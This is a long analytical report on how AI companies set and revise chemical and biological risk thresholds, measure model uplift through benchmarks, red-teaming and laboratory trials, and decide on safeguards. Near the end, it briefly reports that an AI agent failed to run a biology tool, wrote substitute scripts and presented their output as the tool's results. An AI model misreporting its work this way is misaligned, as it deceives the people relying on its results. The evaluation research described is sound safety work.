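OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its own requirements if another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

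Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". The older limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than this comparison suggests, but the clause about rivals did loosen the policy.

A less noticed passage of OpenAI's framework may matter more than the clause written for responding to rivals. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's conduct could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI using that clause, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

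The argument for such clauses, which also supports Google DeepMind's discretion, is that holding back a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The argument is weakest where safeguards differ in quality, because an attacker who fails with one company's model may give up rather than try others. The argument also depends on a company judging its competitor fairly when the company has money at stake.

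### One test result under three frameworks

In a hypothetical test, a company recruits 300 people with science degrees but no specialist training and asks each to plan a harmless laboratory project that resembles part of weapons work. Experts then judge whether each plan would succeed. The plans cover obtaining materials and producing the result, but not releasing it.

| Group of 100 people | Workable plans |
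|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 1 |
| Today's internet, without the model | 4 |
| Today's internet, with the model | 8 |

Compared with today's internet, the model doubles the number of workable plans, a gain of four percentage points. Compared with the tools of 2021, it increases the number eightfold, a gain of seven points. The groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with today's internet runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about eleven, so the test does not establish whether the model helps.

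OpenAI would use the 2021 comparison, which makes the model look most helpful. "High" requires help that enables someone to create a weapon, and a workable plan doesn't show that they could, so the Safety Advisory Group might ask for a laboratory study. If the group followed the company's practice of treating a model as "High" when the company can't rule out that the model has reached that level, it would require safeguards before release while the question remained open.

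Whether a model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold could depend on which of two wordings applies. In the company's May 2025 report, a footnote defines the threshold as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, but the main text describes people using AI to "create/obtain and deploy" them. Help with two stages could be enough under the footnote's definition, but if the main text applies, the test doesn't cover everything the threshold requires. Anthropic would probably add the Level 3 safeguards anyway, as it did for Claude Opus 4, because the test leaves room for doubt.

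Google DeepMind would have to convert the result into expected harm. Suppose that ten people a year would make a serious attempt, and that someone with a workable plan would get through all the remaining stages 1% of the time. A gain of four percentage points then adds

10 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.004 attacks a year,

or one every 250 years. If such an attack killed 10,000 people, the model would add 40 expected deaths a year. If it killed a million, the figure would be 4,000. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on where "severe" begins, and on two or three numbers that the test did not measure. One team could reasonably release it with ordinary safeguards while another refused.

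### Why thresholds go wrong, and why companies keep them flexible

Each of the three results above depended on an undefined word ("meaningful", "significantly" or "severe"). OpenAI sets numbers for its individual tests, but its framework doesn't publish them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, says that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" models. Without a published number, an outsider who disagrees with a decision has little basis for challenging it.

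Companies could tune their models or their tests to stay just below a published numerical threshold. Tests also quickly stop distinguishing between models. Anterola and colleagues describe a set of long written questions about biological threats that no longer separates the leading models because they all score so highly. A company that had tied its safeguards to that score in 2023 would have triggered them based on written knowledge alone, without learning whether anyone could do the laboratory work. Flexibility lets a company drop a bad test or correct a threshold that turns out to describe the wrong thing.

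This flexibility is a problem because the people who use it are usually about to release a model and have a stake in the result. A company could instead set its tests, baseline and passing scores before it tests a given model, and apply any later changes only to the next one. That would preserve most of the benefit of flexibility, with little drawback beyond an occasional unnecessary delay.

### The revisions of 2026

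Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and lists four more versions issued by 8 July. The last, 3.4, was still current in early December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on regular risk reports, with provisions for external review, and separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

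By April the policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (quoted in Anterola et al.). The lower one, CB-1, closely resembles CBRN-3 and covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The upper one, CB-2, covers significant help to groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, whose weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

Earlier versions specified in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The new one calls instead for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right. But the developer now decides what the evidence means for each model after seeing the results.

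The weakness of the wording became obvious when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed the CB-1 threshold. It also wrote that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help with new weapons if the wording of CB-2 was taken literally. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2, because a literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. It did so on 26 May, in version 3.3, "to better track the threat model of concern".

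Critics could fairly call this moving the goalposts, since the company changed the written condition after a model met it. But Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, published a marked-up comparison of the versions, and may well be right that the threshold was not meant to cover help with a literature search. I think both the criticism and the defence are accurate. Together they explain why the timing of a revision matters, since the same change made in January would have looked like routine maintenance.

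On 28 May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", according to OpenAI's announcement (2026). The new document sorts CBRN risk into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the older framework's definition of "High" and Tier 3 repeats its definition of "Critical", so the biological thresholds did not change.

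In OpenAI's examples, Tier 1, the lowest, includes a model that gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and corrects common failures without being asked. In Tier 2, the model's help resembles a conversation with a specialist and "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". It would be hard to decide confidently which of the two tiers a real model belongs in. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned that step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting "can be risky in the wrong hands". None of the CBRN tiers includes a number, although the document describes the tiers as a system that "quantifies" what models can do.

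Tier 1 also includes models that lower barriers for experts, which confirms the gap for experts working with known agents. In other respects the new framework is an improvement. It defines CBRN risk to include accidents as well as attacks, although the tiers still describe only threats. It confirms that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It also commits the company to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The new framework has no clause about rivals, but the one in the Preparedness Framework still applied.

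In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update that older framework before any model reached "Critical". In August 2026 it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might already have reached that level in cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the interim measures: a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and stricter monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September.

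OpenAI has not declared any model "Critical" in biology, and the Astra case concerned a different area. But the biological threshold requires the same response, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The Astra case suggests that a company may have to write those standards after the model that needs them already exists.

### A common threshold

If every company words its threshold differently, the least demanding one can become the standard that others follow. In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, measured in the same way everywhere, with companies free to set stricter ones. In their example from cybersecurity, a simulated attack on a company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Only GPT-5.5, the weaker model, triggered a formal set of safeguards,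 because OpenAI had a cybersecurity threshold and Anthropic did not.

For biology they use much the same formula as in the first section, but also count the harm from each success. They divide an attack into six stages and add an important correction. At some stages there is more than one way through, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. If two independent routes succeed 10% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is

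1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28,

which is higher than either alone. Models of risk that treat every stage as a single barrier therefore make attacks look harder than they are.

Under their proposed floor, experts estimate how much a model helps at each stage and how unsure they are, and many simulations are then run with values drawn from those ranges. A model crosses the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results exceeds a ratio fixed beforehand, such as a doubling of the chance of success. With that ratio, a doubling in one simulation in ten is enough, which makes this a numerical version of the "cannot rule it out" rule. The model must also help mainly at the stages that currently stop people, such as obtaining materials, rather than at the planning stage, where AI already helps a lot.

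The paper acknowledges that nobody can apply this floor yet. No existing test covers the whole process, still distinguishes among the best models, and is accepted across companies. The stage-by-stage estimates do not exist either. Cybersecurity experts can check their estimates against decades of recorded attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that biology experts could never do the same.

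The paper argues for using expected harm, an absolute measure, but the trigger it suggests for biology is a ratio. A model that doubled a negligible chance of harm would therefore count the same as one that doubled a serious chance. The paper also analyses version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although the company had replaced the CB-2 wording nearly two months earlier. This second problem is minor, and it somewhat supports the case for a common standard, since even specialists struggle to compare rules that change this often.

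Agreement would naturally start with the lower thresholds, because the three companies already mean roughly the same thing by them. They are further from agreeing on the upper thresholds. Google DeepMind had no equivalent to these, and OpenAI had not published tests for when a model reaches "Critical". A research consortium led by FAR.AI, working in connection with the EU's AI Act, is trying to produce the missing estimates for CBRN risk.

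## Measuring whether a model helps people do dangerous biology

Testers use stand-in tasks to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The cheapest is a set of questions that a computer can mark in minutes, and the most realistic is a laboratory study in which beginners work for weeks with harmless materials. Questions and written plans mostly measure the knowledge stage (*k* in the formula from the first section), and only laboratory studies measure hands-on skill (*s*).

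### Question benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In the hardest version, each question lists several statements, and an answer scores only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. As the first section mentioned, the experts averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

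Both scores look low because the marking is strict. Suppose a question has six statements, and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The chance of getting the whole question right is

0.78<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.23,

which is close to the experts' average. Someone who judges each statement correctly 87% of the time would score 0.87<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.43, which is close to o3's result. Real questions have between four and ten statements, and errors are probably not independent, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that o3 could double the experts' score with a fairly modest advantage on each judgement.

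The test shows whether a model can solve a problem that an expert has already described in technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention or how to tell a good answer from a confident bad one. Most of Turner's (2026) review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is about the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

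Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that AI systems scored below experts on most public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 but soon approached full marks. Epoch AI treated the virology test as an exception because models still had room to improve. Anthropic, however, called it saturated in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on abilities and risks that it published with the model in May 2025. The company had set its warning level at the experts' average score, which even its previous model had exceeded. The test could still rank models, but every new model would set off the warning.

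Opus 4 had mixed results on other question sets. It reached the human baseline on three of four tests of laboratory research skills but did much worse than people at interpreting figures. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27, while two older Claude models each beat experts on 18. Anthropic thought human marking made this test unreliable.

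### Giving the model a whole task

Developers can also test a model by giving it a long task and the software tools to complete it. Anthropic used two such tasks in virology that each required the model to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would have suggested that the model did not need stronger safeguards, and a score above 80% would have suggested that it did. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

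Those scores are based on the best of five attempts, a choice that can raise a score substantially. On a separate set of questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but its score rose to 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. The company preferred the average here because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. That reasoning works for a novice, but an expert could probably rule out many of the bad answers, so the average may understate how much the model would help an expert.

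By June 2026, leading models matched or beat human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step tasks that need both biology and programming. The paper left out any task that a model refused, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and try to get dangerous help from it. They can follow up on vague answers and raise subjects too sensitive to put in a question set that several companies share. For Opus 4, Anthropic had biosecurity staff from the consulting firm Deloitte spend three days questioning both the normal model and a version without trained refusals.

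The specialists wrote a report on whether releasing the model without Level 3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, but had no pass mark to apply. They found substantially higher risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but the model made critical errors that would have stopped many people. In a separate exercise, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to give experts substantial help in developing new weapons.

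Red-teaming has no control group, so the specialists have to estimate what an attacker could have found without the model. They also know which questions to ask and can spot mistakes, so their experience is a poor guide to a beginner's. When a company consults only a few specialists, one who is unusually worried or relaxed can change the conclusion.

### Written planning trials

A planning trial adds the missing control group. In Anthropic's trials, this group has only the internet. The trial for Opus 4 followed the two-day format described earlier, with eight to ten people in each group. The groups with AI used a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

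The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant still made critical errors.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but the company judged the result too close to rule out the need for Level 3 safeguards. That was sensible given how small the groups were. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the acceptable level.

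No model could have reached the higher figure, a ratio of 5, in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score with AI would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two averages, the largest possible value was 0.75. A ratio depends on the control group's score as well as on how much the model helps, so a threshold set as a ratio can become unreachable without anyone noticing.

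Anthropic called written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, but few companies had published even one. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a human trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

### Novices at a screen

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tests over two months, switching between AI and only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were split between the two conditions and typically did one long task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The AI users could consult several mid-2025 models and check one against another.

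The 4.16-fold improvement mentioned in the first section comes from this study, but Zhang and colleagues calculated it as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives

0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 0.18.

This is close to the accuracy the paper reports for novices with AI, which is just over 17%. Those novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large gain.

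On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But on most tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%.

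The exception was a long virology task on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone had been given the published paper containing the key method, so nobody needed AI to find it. Some of AI's advantage on the other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right source. The researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions from the human version of the task, which makes this comparison less reliable.

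The study is stronger in its number of tasks than in its number of participants. Only ten novices did the written tests, and some participants had tested language models before. Still, 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, and it is hard to attribute a share that high to the small sample.

### A laboratory pilot at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. The procedure is common and takes about three days. Five participants could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

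On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would have a lead at least this large by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five without AI had succeeded by then, but its description of the two attempts accounts for only two.

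The pilot's observations were more useful than its quantitative results. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could also use images and sound, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed volunteers down.

The researchers also found that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most volunteers could do it without AI, although staff had helped anyone who got stuck. They concluded that studies like this should record in detail where people fail instead of aiming for statistical significance. That summer, however, the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial that its researchers hoped was large enough to produce a statistically significant result.

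### The Active Site trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues, introduced in the first section, ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to have the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. They blocked AI tools for everyone else, including the AI summaries in search engines.

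All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol. They received only safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks made up a core sequence resembling the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers had registered completion of all three as their main measure before the trial began, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

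| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that cannot copy itself (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest difference in success rates was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% in the AI group and 63% in the other group, a difference that met the standard (P = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than its P value alone would indicate, because the researchers tested for differences on several tasks in two ways, and the second way excludes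 people who dropped out.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. These results are not independent, because someone who starts well is counted again at each later step. But they suggest that AI helped people begin tasks and get further into them, even where it did not help more people finish.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

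The main result depends on nine people. Four of 77 finished with AI, and five of 76 finished without it, so the ratio of the two rates is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79.

The completion rate was about a fifth lower in the AI group than in the comparison group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio of the two rates would have been 1.18, and AI would have appeared to help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

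A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. The internet-only group had 5 successes and 71 failures, a completion rate of about 7%. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, to 10 to 71, the rate would rise to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance of detecting it would have been 73%.

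The study had low statistical power because the tasks turned out to be much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide.

The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the many successes in growing cells help to estimate the effect on tasks where few people succeeded. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI raised the success rate about 1.4-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35).

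The direct count and the statistical model therefore give estimates on opposite sides of 1. Which is the better guide depends on whether AI helps with hard tasks much as it does with easier ones. The AI group did slightly worse on the DNA task, which is a reason to doubt that. Both methods, though, make an effect much above 2.6-fold unlikely for these models and novices. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

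### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the study's participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

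| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.33, almost the same as the statistical model's later estimate for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The virologists may have estimated AI's effect fairly well despite misjudging how often novices would succeed, although with only 17 virologists this could easily be chance.

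The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants finished with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would have only roughly doubled their original estimate of the risk, since many other things affect *N* × *k* × *m* × *s* × *r*.

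### Why the screen and the laboratory gave different results

Chance may account for some of the gap. In the screen study, the 95% interval for the odds ratio began at 2.63, equivalent to novices being about 2.4 times as accurate with AI. The upper end of the laboratory estimate was 2.62, so the two ranges overlap slightly. But the central estimates, about 3.5 and 1.4, are far enough apart that most researchers have looked for a cause other than chance.

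Hong and colleagues suggest that novices cannot get as much help from a model as experts can. Experts write the benchmark questions, whereas a novice has to notice the problem, describe it and judge the answer. The screen study supports this, since the models usually did better alone than when people used them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Better training in using AI might therefore have produced more uplift. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

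Hands-on skill is the more familiar explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if watching someone do the work teaches things text does not. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped.

But the results for growing cells fit this explanation badly. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone, and AI also appeared to help most with this task. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. They draw on about 60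 years of combined laboratory experience, which is useful but doesn't measure what novices can do.

A reanalysis from November 2026 points to a third cause, bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and others at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND compared participants' chats with their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right materials and method before starting work at the bench. A model with enough information should have been able to help with that choice, because it requires no manual skill.

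The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made bench work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

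Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have matched them even with good advice. And a wrong choice recorded in a notebook didn't always come from the model. Still, the models often gave incorrect advice, which could explain why the AI group did no better than the internet-only group at a task where AI should have given them an advantage.

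How soon uplift increases depends on which explanation is right. If the models' mistakes were the main problem, newer models should produce more uplift even if their users don't change. If the problem was that novices ask poor questions, practice and better software will help, but more slowly. A shortage of hands-on skill would last longest, at least until machines do more of the work. All three probably contributed, and the reanalysis makes the models' mistakes look more important than they did when the trial came out.

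The trial also left out parts of the real problem. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. But they had only 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, whereas a determined person might keep going for a year.

### Evidence from stronger models in 2026

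The Active Site trial mostly tested models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the 39-day trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Developers have since released several generations of models, and the newer results are mostly higher.

*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the virology test and Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, scored 57.4%. It also describes a trial in which people planned a virology project on paper. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Plans that people wrote with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. This is clear progress, although one critical failure can be enough to ruin a project.

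Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in the DNA task. The newer models also handled badly written questions much better, which matters because novices tend to ask them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance doesn't ensure that a novice will succeed, but it removes one reason for the disappointing results of 2025.

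AI has also become better at using specialist software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could take the first steps in operating biological tools, which could lower the expertise people need to use them. They recommended further tests of whether agents can do design work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Earlier tests often used tidy figures from scientific papers, but real laboratory work produces unclear images and conflicting observations. A model that can interpret these would be more useful to someone troubleshooting a failed experiment.

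In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its lower threshold. By September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the successor to that threshold, CB-1, meaning the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". Anthropic still thought, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

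The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 had raised more concern about help to experts. Anthropic also placed that model below CB-2, the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could still significantly help well-resourced attackers.

An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision depended mainly on the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had assessed whether the model could help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability. They estimated that the human specialists in the comparison had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic had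 let outsiders examine the model for some other risks but had not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological risk.

These criticisms are fair, and they show how the measurement problem has changed. The company no longer rules out the danger from novices, so the main uncertainty is how much models help them in practice. Measuring help to experts is difficult because written tests are becoming too easy for the models and few people are qualified to mark the answers. The Los Alamos and Active Site studies both tested novices, and Active Site has suggested running similar trials with doctoral students.

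Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would help settle the question about novices. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Rodriguez and colleagues think stronger models could produce more uplift than the first trial found. But if 6.6% of the internet-only group again finished, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A trial could use fewer people if it gave them more time or used tasks that about half of them could complete.

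## Releasing a model when the danger cannot be ruled out

By the spring of 2025, tests could no longer show that the best models were safe in the hands of novices, but they did not show that the models were dangerous. A company in that position can release the model as usual, wait for better evidence, or release it with safeguards that may prove unnecessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all chose the last option between 22 May and 1 August.

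### Three decisions in ten weeks

Anthropic made most of its decision before it had test results. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the lower CBRN threshold to need only ordinary protections, but had noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work. It therefore decided to put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them, because it wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice in making them work.

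Some outside testers told Anthropic that this next model, Claude Opus 4, performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. After testing, Anthropic could rule out that the model had reached its upper threshold, but not its lower one. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the worry was that the model could help "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May.

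Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, with only the ordinary protections. The evidence for treating it differently from Opus 4 was mixed. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two long virology tasks, and scores between 50% and 80% were supposed to prompt more evaluation. In the planning trial, participants had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. The company planned more tests but did not expect them to change its mind. It may well have been right, since expert red-teamers found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. Still, whether a developer concludes that it can rule out the danger depends partly on its judgement about when to stop testing.

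On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model did no better than its predecessors on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. SecureBio's testers judged it about as capable as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten hard questions of that kind, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5.

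Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no trained refusals. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. In one of SecureBio's tests, the agent failed to run a biological design tool, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's results.

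OpenAI treated the model as "High" anyway, because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and small steps could add up. After a warning from its advisers, it also went beyond its framework's requirements and added safeguards before launch against experts using the model to make known agents more easily. Neither of its thresholds covers that case.

The commentary *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* said OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time. Until then, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe because they were not capable enough to be dangerous, but now its argument depended on the safeguards working.

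In August, OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5, but it applied the "High" treatment only to the version that reasons at length before answering, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI did not extend that treatment to its quicker "Instant" models until GPT-5.5 Instant, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. The company sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous capability level to give itself some warning. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) confirmed that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN, but left open whether it had reached the dangerous level. The finding rested mainly on the model's general abilities and on the judgement of 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, who estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They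 thought it helped substantially more than searching the web with some parts of an attack. Other outside testers found that the model made errors only an expert would notice.

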